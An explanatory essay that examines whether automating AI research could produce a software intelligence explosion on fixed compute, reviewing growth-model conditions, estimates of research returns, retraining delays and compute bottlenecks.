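# The software intelligence explosion: can automated AI research accelerate without more compute?

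## The feedback loop and the condition for acceleration

A software intelligence explosion would be a runaway speed-up in AI progress on a fixed stock of chips. AI systems would do the research that improves AI software, and the improved software would do more and better research, so progress would keep accelerating. No one has observed this, but it has become a practical concern because AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, forecasts that AI will do most AI research work within a few years, and possibly all of it.

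AI software means everything other than hardware that determines what an AI system can do: its algorithms, its training data and methods, its code, and the scaffolding of tools and prompts around a trained model. Compute means computing hardware and its use. Developers use it to train models, to run experiments that test new ideas, and to run finished models, which in this scenario would include the AI systems doing the research. Full automation is the point at which AI can do every task in AI research without human researchers. A software intelligence explosion, strictly defined, is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with no growth in compute.

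Compute would probably keep growing in reality, but Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, assume it stops so that they can test whether software alone could sustain the acceleration. Software is worth studying separately because its feedback loop is short. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, compare its delays with those for chips. Training a frontier model takes about three months, and smaller improvements to a finished model take much less. A new chip design can enter production within weeks, but factories would need many months, perhaps a year, to make as many new chips as there are old ones. New chip factories take years to build. Software research is also entirely digital and happens inside the AI companies, so they will probably automate it before anyone can automate chip-making.

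The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, listed self-improving AI among the milestones to come. The essay also describes a feedback loop through faster chips, and Ord (2026) retells the arithmetic in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose AI does the research that doubles computer speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) framed the question in economic terms, as one about the returns on reinvesting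 cognitive labour in better minds. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model of AI takeoff (2023) discussed a loop through software alone, under the name "software-only singularity".

### Eth and Davidson's argument

Training a frontier model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run many copies as an automated research workforce. In early 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, put the size of this workforce at hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues, who include both of them, make a similar estimate from token output. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that takes a human researcher one day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, compared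 with the thousands that leading AI companies employ, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than present systems do, but it might need far more at first. Eth and Davidson note that if the first capable systems had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to reduce this extra thinking time quickly. They estimated in 2025 that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and roughly estimate that it would double every month or two soon after full automation.

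That would be a single jump to a higher speed. Progress may not keep accelerating after that, because researchers find the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency with which the chips run AI researchers. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six, four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers, and each later one takes 50% more than the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month, and so on. In that case, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

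Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the outcomes differ because each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce. Progress therefore accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

### Deriving the condition

The general form of the argument comes from growth economics, where Charles Jones introduced the underlying model in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues write the pace of progress as

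dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace of progress responds to more labour at one time. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If it is below one, the pace less than doubles because the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how strongly past progress makes the next improvement harder. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of software, A^(−β) · E^λ. If β is positive and labour stays constant, every improvement lowers this growth rate.

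While humans do the research, E depends on hiring. Under full automation it depends on A, and Chan and colleagues assume it is proportional to A, so E = kA for some constant k. This assumption is safest if A measures inference efficiency, meaning how little compute a model needs to perform a given task. If inference efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If A instead measures training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model to a given ability, doubling A yields better researchers rather than more researchers. E = kA then holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to ability, which Chan and colleagues concede is potentially questionable. Eth and Davidson deal with this difficulty by defining a gain in ability as a doubling of software when it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would.

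Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β), and so a growth rate of c · A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Put as a ratio, r = λ/β must exceed one.

This ratio, r = λ/β, is the returns to research effort: the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When research labour and software both grow at steady percentage rates, A^(−β) · E^λ must stay constant. β times the growth rate of software must then equal λ times the growth rate of labour, so software grows λ/β times as fast as labour. The same result holds for human researchers, so economists can try to estimate r from past data before full automation arrives.

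Eth and Davidson illustrate different values of r by supposing that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. They set λ to one, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it.

| r | Length of the first five doublings, in days | Total for a 32-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 150 days |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 | about 73 days |

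Progress slows if r is below one, is exponential if r equals one, and accelerates if r is above one, until r falls, as it eventually must when software nears physical limits. The top row shows that progress can be fast even if it fizzles out. Eth and Davidson estimate that a thirtyfold gain in under a year is roughly what frontier AI already achieves from software and hardware together, and here it would come from systems that could already do all AI research. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at between 30 and 60 percent, assuming full automation, fixed hardware and no deliberate human effort to slow progress.

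### A worked example

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper turns the model into dates. It uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three areas of AI research, so λ − β is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 percent as long. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software alone doubles training efficiency. The next doublings take about 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. A tenfold rise in the growth rate requires log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Chan and colleagues round up to nine and add them:

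4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then a year's worth of progress at the present pace would take about five weeks.

The starting point of 4.5 months is cautious in one respect, because it reflects the pace of today's largely human research and leaves out the jump in speed from a sudden, enormous increase in the workforce. All the durations scale with the first doubling, so if it takes one month, as Eth and Davidson have it, the same parameters give a further tenfold speed-up in just under four months. But the example ignores any shortage of compute or data, and it keeps λ and β constant.

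It also depends on an unusually high value of λ, 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, as though extra researchers made each other more productive. As Ord points out, the standard model keeps λ at or below one to allow for duplicated work and the difficulty of coordinating more people. The value of λ matters even if the ratio r is about right, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference λ − β. Halving both parameters, to 0.70 and 0.505, leaves r at 1.39, but each doubling then takes 87 percent as long as the last, a tenfold speed-up needs 17 doublings, and the 17 months become about 32. With λ at one and the same r, it would take about 23 months. So r determines whether progress would accelerate, but even a perfect estimate of r isn't enough to work out how quickly it would do so.

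The notation can be confusing because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, not for the ratio λ/β. The two cross one at the same point but are different quantities. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, both are 1.39 because β is almost exactly one. If λ and β were both halved, the ratio would still be 1.39, but Ord's exponent would drop to about 1.20.

A deeper doubt is whether the equation itself is right. Eth and Davidson defend it by pointing out that many technologies have improved roughly exponentially while research effort grew exponentially at a different rate. But they also say the equation is one of the more plausible places for a mistake that would overturn their analysis. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, which is far from the rates in the example.

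### How long each loop takes

In the equation, an improvement makes the researchers more productive as soon as they find it. Many real improvements have to wait for a training run, and frontier runs can last three months or more. In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, which is too short for a run of that length.

Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to reduce the delay from long training runs. AI researchers could concentrate on improvements that don't need a long run, such as better scaffolding, better prompts and short bouts of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), or find ways to modify parts of existing models. They could also make the runs shorter. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could use a factor of three to finish sooner and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. If each run takes a constant fraction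 of the time of the one before, the total time stays finite however many runs there are. For example, if the first run takes two months and each later run is 75 percent as long as the last, all of them together take eight months. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs are not available for making the AI researchers better, and Eth and Davidson accept that a developer might be unable to shorten every run while keeping r above one.

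In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson tried to estimate how much retraining delays acceleration. On Davidson's median assumptions, software efficiency must double about five times before its growth rate doubles. (This number is 1/(λ − β) in the notation above. It is 2.6 with Chan and colleagues' averages and 5.1 with those averages halved, so Davidson's median is much closer to the slower case.) To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time, which requires one more doubling of efficiency. Acceleration therefore takes six doublings instead of five, or about 20 percent longer.

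A spreadsheet simulation in the same note gives a much larger delay. The time until the model's software goes to infinity rises from about 5 months to 16 with a 100-day training run at the start, and to 10 with a 30-day run. The estimates differ because the 20 percent figure is based on companies shortening their runs gradually as research speeds up, while in the simulation full automation arrives suddenly, when runs still take months. The effect of training time therefore depends a good deal on how abruptly full automation arrives. Retraining doesn't stop the acceleration in either calculation.

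Ord examines how a delay changes the mathematics. If r is above one, the continuous equation has a singularity, meaning that A reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord replaces the smooth process with separate trips round the loop and calls the duration of each trip the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many trips fit into any finite period. Each trip adds a finite amount, so A remains finite at every date. Growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, A reaches infinity in finite time under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², but grows doubly exponentially in the version with fixed steps. A singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Eth and Davidson's ever-shorter training runs would meet that condition if the shortening could continue forever, which Ord thinks is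 highly unlikely.

This rules out a singularity but not an explosion, since acceleration can sustain itself without a singularity. Once the loop can get no shorter, however, growth keeps accelerating only if each cycle brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord finds it quite plausible that the gain would stay constant. In that case growth accelerates while AI replaces human researchers and the loop shortens, then becomes steadily exponential at machine speed, and levels off as the software nears its limits. The two paths could look alike in their early stages. Growth of 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third is faster than exponential, but would never reach a singularity if the pattern continued. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require frontier developers to report their generation times, particularly for the main training run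 and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

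## Estimates of the returns to AI research

Researchers estimate r from data on human research, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort over the same period. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the method to frontier AI companies, with efficiency growing by 0.92 log points a year and research staff by 0.86. A growth rate in log points is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so efficiency rises by a factor of e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year, and staff by e^0.86, or about 2.4. The estimate is then

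r = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Each doubling of research effort therefore makes AI about 2.1 (2^1.07) times as efficient. This estimate is only slightly above 2, the threshold for acceleration.

The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four rates that differ widely. Half the weight goes to a rate of 1.17 a year, which is how fast the compute needed to run a model at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, has fallen. Three measures of training efficiency share the other half: 0.99 for language models, 0.92 for image recognition, and 0.09 when counting only improvements that help equally at every scale of training. Using only the 1.17 rate would give an r of 1.36, while using only the 0.09 rate would give about 0.1.

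Other estimates use older data and cover different fields. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied computer chess in 2024. Their central estimate is the only one below 1 in Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates. Ho and Parker Whitfill covered three fields of AI research in a 2025 essay for the research group Epoch AI.

| Source | Method | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
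| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Past efficiency gains against research effort | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
| Eth and Davidson | Estimates for several fields, adjusted by judgement | AI and other algorithms | None given | About 1–4, or 0.5–2 with compute fixed |
| Ho and Whitfill | Efficiency gains against published research | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Same | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
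| Ho and Whitfill | Same | Reinforcement learning | Between about 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38–2.71 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference efficiency against company staff | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's central estimates of r, which range from 0.8 for chess and 1.4 for image recognition to 3.5 for programs that solve Boolean satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle. They add a rough figure for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year, so r would be about 4. Their range of 1 to 4 also allows for kinds of progress not included in the efficiency data. Both this range and their lower range for fixed compute are judgements, not statistical intervals.

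Most of the central values are above one, but only the interval for language models excludes values below one. The estimates are also not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Eth and Davidson's range draws on Epoch AI's work on chess and computer vision. Davidson's August 2025 follow-up with Tom Houlden also takes its central value of 1.2 and its range of 0.4 to 3.6 from computer vision.

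### Problems with the measurements

No one can observe total research effort directly, so researchers count authors or employees. A narrow count misses work in neighbouring fields. The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to computer vision, and OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the academic research that OpenAI builds on. Ho and Whitfill think academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies. If so, a fuller count would show slower growth in effort, and the estimate of r would be higher. But Chan and colleagues point out that the error can go either way, depending on whether the omitted fields grow faster or slower than the ones counted.

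The estimate of r depends heavily on which companies' staff are counted. Tadepalli's growth rate of 0.86 reflects headcounts at OpenAI and other leading companies since late 2022, but research and engineering staff across the sector grow by only about 23 percent a year. Dividing the same efficiency growth by that rate would raise r from 1.07 to more than 4.

Most estimates also measure training efficiency, although inference efficiency determines how many automated researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. No one knows whether this makes the estimates of r too high or too low. Tadepalli's rates for language models are fairly close, at 1.17 for inference and 0.99 for training, but the inference rate is estimated from prices and covers only open-weight models (those that anyone can download) between April 2024 and November 2025. Chan and colleagues want a measure that includes both kinds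 of efficiency, but no one has worked out how to weigh one against the other.

Growth in compute probably makes the estimates too high. Companies acquired far more chips during the period studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from larger experiments, or from ideas that pay off only in large training runs. Researchers could also find easy improvements each time they reached a new scale, and Eth and Davidson note that this source of progress would end if compute stopped growing. They therefore lower their range to between 0.5 and 2.

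Ho and Whitfill make a similar correction explicitly. As an alternative to counting publications, they combine the growth of OpenAI's staff (0.85 log points a year) with that of its compute spending (1.3), giving compute about two-thirds of the weight. Research input then grows by about 1.15 a year and training efficiency by about 1.1, so r is about 0.96 even before they hold compute fixed. If compute stops growing and labour keeps its one-third weight, doubling the workforce adds a third as much to research input as doubling both. That divides all their estimates of r by three, which puts them all below one. The size of the correction depends on how easily labour can replace compute, but one this large would reverse the conclusion that most readers draw from the table.

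Counting gains made after the main training run would raise estimates of r. Most estimates leave out fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, but some individual techniques improve performance in a particular area as much as five times more training compute would. Eth and Davidson think that improvements that multiply the gains from better training could up to double r, and that new abilities that efficiency data don't capture could plausibly double it again. These factors are guesses, but they are large enough to offset much of the correction for compute.

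For output, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress in each field, so they had to assume that progress was steady. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up progress, and an average over earlier years would not reflect this.

### The experiments Ho and Whitfill propose

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistics on the same historical data will settle little, and that controlled experiments would now be more useful. They propose to

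- vary algorithms and training data separately, to find out how much software progress comes from better data. If data account for most of it, an explosion becomes less likely;
- give researchers compute budgets at random and compare how many useful innovations they produce. In the historical data, the organisations with the most compute also tend to have the most researchers, and random budgets would separate the two;
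- test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of compute for experiments would matter less.

The last experiment is the hardest to carry out because testing an idea at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that much. The experiments wouldn't produce a new value of r by themselves, but they would show whether the main assumptions behind estimates of r hold, and so which of the corrections above to apply.

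### Tadepalli's two conditions

The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible and gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, and so would enough copies of a weak AI system.

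Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a single task, so improvement at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency. The number of human researchers and the compute that runs AI researchers are fixed. The tasks are complements, so more work on one only partly makes up for a shortage of work on another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how far it can do so and is below one in this model.

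Suppose AI learns to do more and more tasks but never needs less compute to do them. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000 can do the work of at most 2,000 researchers. Automating more tasks lets the company spread this work more evenly, but the total stays at 2,000. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of constant size makes slower and slower progress.

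Now suppose AI becomes ever cheaper to run but never learns the remaining tasks. Humans still have to do those, and this puts a ceiling on research output of

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the output of the human researchers working alone and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. With half the tasks automated and σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, unlimited AI labour would raise output about sixfold and no further. If σ were zero, so that work on one task could not replace work on another at all, output would only double, because the human researchers could at best put twice as much effort into the half that remains.

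Each kind of progress therefore has a limit that only the other can lift, and in the long run the slower of the two determines the growth of research output. If a 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by μ percent, a software intelligence explosion requires both

λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The expression on the left is the efficiency return, which is r applied to inference efficiency. The expression on the right is the capability return, the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Neither condition requires full automation. Some tasks always remain for humans in this model, but progress can still accelerate if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough.

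### The calibration

The efficiency return is the 1.07 from the calculation above. For the capability return, Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50 percent reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to increased training compute.

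The next step is to turn longer horizons into a larger share of automated work, which depends on how much research work consists of long tasks. From METR's timings of human professionals, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. The human-only share of work then shrinks by 1.31 log points for every log point of growth in the horizon. Putting the numbers together gives

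(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

(The rounded inputs shown here give a slightly higher figure.) The capability return is far above one, but it depends on little data. Only 15 tasks in the sample took humans more than four hours, and these determine the figure of 1.31. Tadepalli's lowest alternative, 0.52, would reduce the capability return to about 1.4, which is still above one.

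To see how uncertainty in the inputs affects the result, Tadepalli draws all six at random 200,000 times. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the draws, only the capability condition in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Efficiency gives the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the draws, so it is the more likely obstacle. The result also depends more on the rate of efficiency progress than on all the other inputs together. The two conditions never hold together in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but they do in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

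The 49 percent is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. That evidence is noisy and describes past AI development. The draws divide fairly evenly because the central efficiency return is very close to one and its uncertainty is wide. Weighting the four efficiency estimates differently would change the share considerably. In the model, lowering the efficiency return by about 6 percent from its central value would prevent an explosion.

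The model also omits factors that could matter more than its inputs. It does not include compute for experiments, so it cannot account for a shortage of that compute. It treats better-than-human judgement about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency, which may understate its value. The more reliable result is that the chance of both conditions holding is lower than the chance of either one alone.

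### The case for strongly diminishing returns

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) is more sceptical, estimating in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the present feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the supporting arguments: AI can automate only short stretches of research, each gain in ability speeds up research less than the last, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and overall progress shows no sign of accelerating. Smith also reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, using a model published in November 2026, conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

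The main reply is that these arguments rely on quantities that don't settle the question. A loop in which humans still do many of the tasks will be weak even if r is well above one, because human work limits the output. The loop's present strength is better evidence of how far automation still has to go than of what would happen afterwards. Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model from *The economics of recursive self-improvement*, a July 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. Chan and colleagues cite the same paper when they write that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

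Rising costs are also compatible with a high r. Total spending includes chips, while r compares software progress with research labour. The estimates in the table already allow for ideas getting harder to find. The spending argument has more force if research needs ever more compute for experiments, because a larger automated workforce would not remove that constraint. Smith responds to the claim that progress has not accelerated by citing METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic did speed up, mostly because of AI.

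Later evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) bears more directly on Tadepalli's calculation. Naam compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with the tasks that AI completes inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would leave the capability return unchanged, because the formula uses only the horizon's growth rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October 2026. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, the capability condition would fail if the horizon on real research took longer than about 15 months to double. On METR's tests, it doubles in a little over four months.

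## Whether compute would become the bottleneck

The standard model treats labour as the only input to research, but AI research also needs experiments, which require compute. Researchers can seldom tell whether a new training method will work without testing it. Millions of AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips could design better experiments and stop failing ones early, but those savings would run out, and progress would slow as ideas got harder to find. Davidson calls this the best objection to a software intelligence explosion and examines it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

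### The ceiling on research speed

Economists often describe production from two inputs with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [w·K^ρ + (1 − w)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, all set to one at their present levels. The weight w determines how much compute matters relative to labour. Here σ measures how easily labour replaces compute, whereas Tadepalli uses it for substitution between research tasks. If σ is below one, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With compute fixed at its present level, the pace then cannot exceed w^(1/ρ), however much labour is added. If w is 1/2, the ceiling is (1/2)^(−5) = 32 times the present pace at ρ = −0.2 and (1/2)^(−2) = 4 times at ρ = −0.5.

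The table gives the speed-up for different amounts of labour, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
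| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

No one had measured σ for AI research in early 2025, so writers at Epoch AI used a value of 0.7 from American manufacturing. They concluded that an explosion would stop before software became ten times as efficient. According to Forethought, economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. The ceiling also depends on compute's weight. Ho and Whitfill set this weight at about two-thirds, which at ρ = −0.2 would lower the ceiling from 32 to 7.6. A weight of one-third would raise it to 243.

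Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine this function with the standard model and work out when growth can accelerate without limit. In the notation used here, the condition is

- r > 1 if σ is above one, as in the standard model;
- r × (1 − w) > 1 if σ is exactly one, which is the correction that Ho and Whitfill apply;
- β < 0 if σ is below one, so ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves.

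Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion. But an enormous acceleration is still possible if σ is slightly below one. At σ = 0.95, with equal weights, the ceiling on the acceleration is about 500,000-fold, and software would probably reach other limits first.

### Evidence from four AI companies

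Whitfill and Wu also made the first estimate of σ for AI research, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assume each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff. In that case, σ is the percentage by which a company raises its research compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. Their baseline model gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute would not block an explosion.

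The second model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, so it replaces research compute with the number of such experiments that the compute can run. If frontier training runs become ten times as large, the same chips can run only a tenth as many experiments. This model gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

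The same data give opposite estimates of σ depending on whether the price used is that of compute or of a near-frontier experiment. The companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute while its price fell steeply relative to wages. Spending a larger share on something that has become cheaper implies that they were substituting it for labor, so with this price σ is above one. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. With that price, the companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as if they couldn't do without it, and σ is close to zero.

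The data are too limited to decide between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, the ratio in a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the frontier model, this assumption makes the number of experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. The assumption also puts the same compute figures on both sides of the regression, so part of the model's very close fit is automatic. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from sources such as job postings.

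The baseline result also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu use a different method, σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and labour mild complements. Better data may become available, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Similar figures from several companies over several years would make the one-third assumption unnecessary.

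### Davidson's replies

Davidson argues that research needs experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so experiments and AI labour grow together. This answers the baseline version of the objection but not the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu point out that an efficiency gain increases the effective size of research runs and frontier runs by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

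AI researchers might not need near-frontier experiments if they could extrapolate from small ones. They could run a thousand times as many experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a constant advantage like this doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. Researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, learning from experiments that are ever smaller relative to a frontier run. That may be difficult. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas work well at small scale but disappoint at large scale.

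Davidson's better argument is historical. Over the past ten years, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero. The evidence is weaker if the growth of training runs itself contributed to software progress, because that could have hidden the effect of fewer experiments.

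Davidson also doubts that a simple CES function can describe such a large change. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while an explosion would increase labour many thousandfold. Estimates over longer periods tend to find easier substitution, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise production, and fast AI researchers might reorganise theirs in days or weeks. These points weaken both Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero and the manufacturing figure equally. But they mostly make σ more uncertain, since a function untested over this range could be wrong in either direction.

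The economic estimates also count only additional workers, not better or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. The median answer was six times. This is a reason to expect a higher σ, although even an excellent researcher may need a large training run to confirm an idea.

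Finally, Davidson finds the implied ceilings too low to believe. After discussing with AI researchers what unlimited labour could achieve, Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, which leaves ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range rests on judgement rather than measurement. Within it, Davidson expects compute to make little difference until AI labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But the effect seems to start earlier in the table, where a thousand times the labour gives a speed-up of only 10 at ρ = −0.2, compared with 32 at ρ = 0.

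Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that extra labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace of progress inside an AI company without running into a compute bottleneck, and concludes that the most pessimistic views are wrong. With equal weights, a doubling makes ρ = −1 hard to believe, because even unlimited labour could only double the pace. But a doubling is compatible with the manufacturing value of about −0.4, at which five times the labour would double the pace. Davidson accepts that compute could still become a bottleneck later.

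### Algorithms that need scale

A fixed stock of chips would also limit the size of training runs, which could slow software progress even if experiments needed no compute. Some algorithms have large benefits only in large training runs. Epoch AI argues that a few of these, together with better training data, may account for much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a steady supply of new ideas.

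*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence. The researchers tried to account for an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

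They then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to even an early transformer. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, whose benefit also grows with scale, adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. For very small training runs, total progress over the period may have been only about 20-fold.

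The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, because the largest LSTM had only about 20 million parameters. The reconstructed total is also 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Even so, the result shows how measured progress can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever-larger transformers, all with the same further improvement, to two baselines. Their efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year relative to the LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer, so all of the apparent progress comes from larger training runs.

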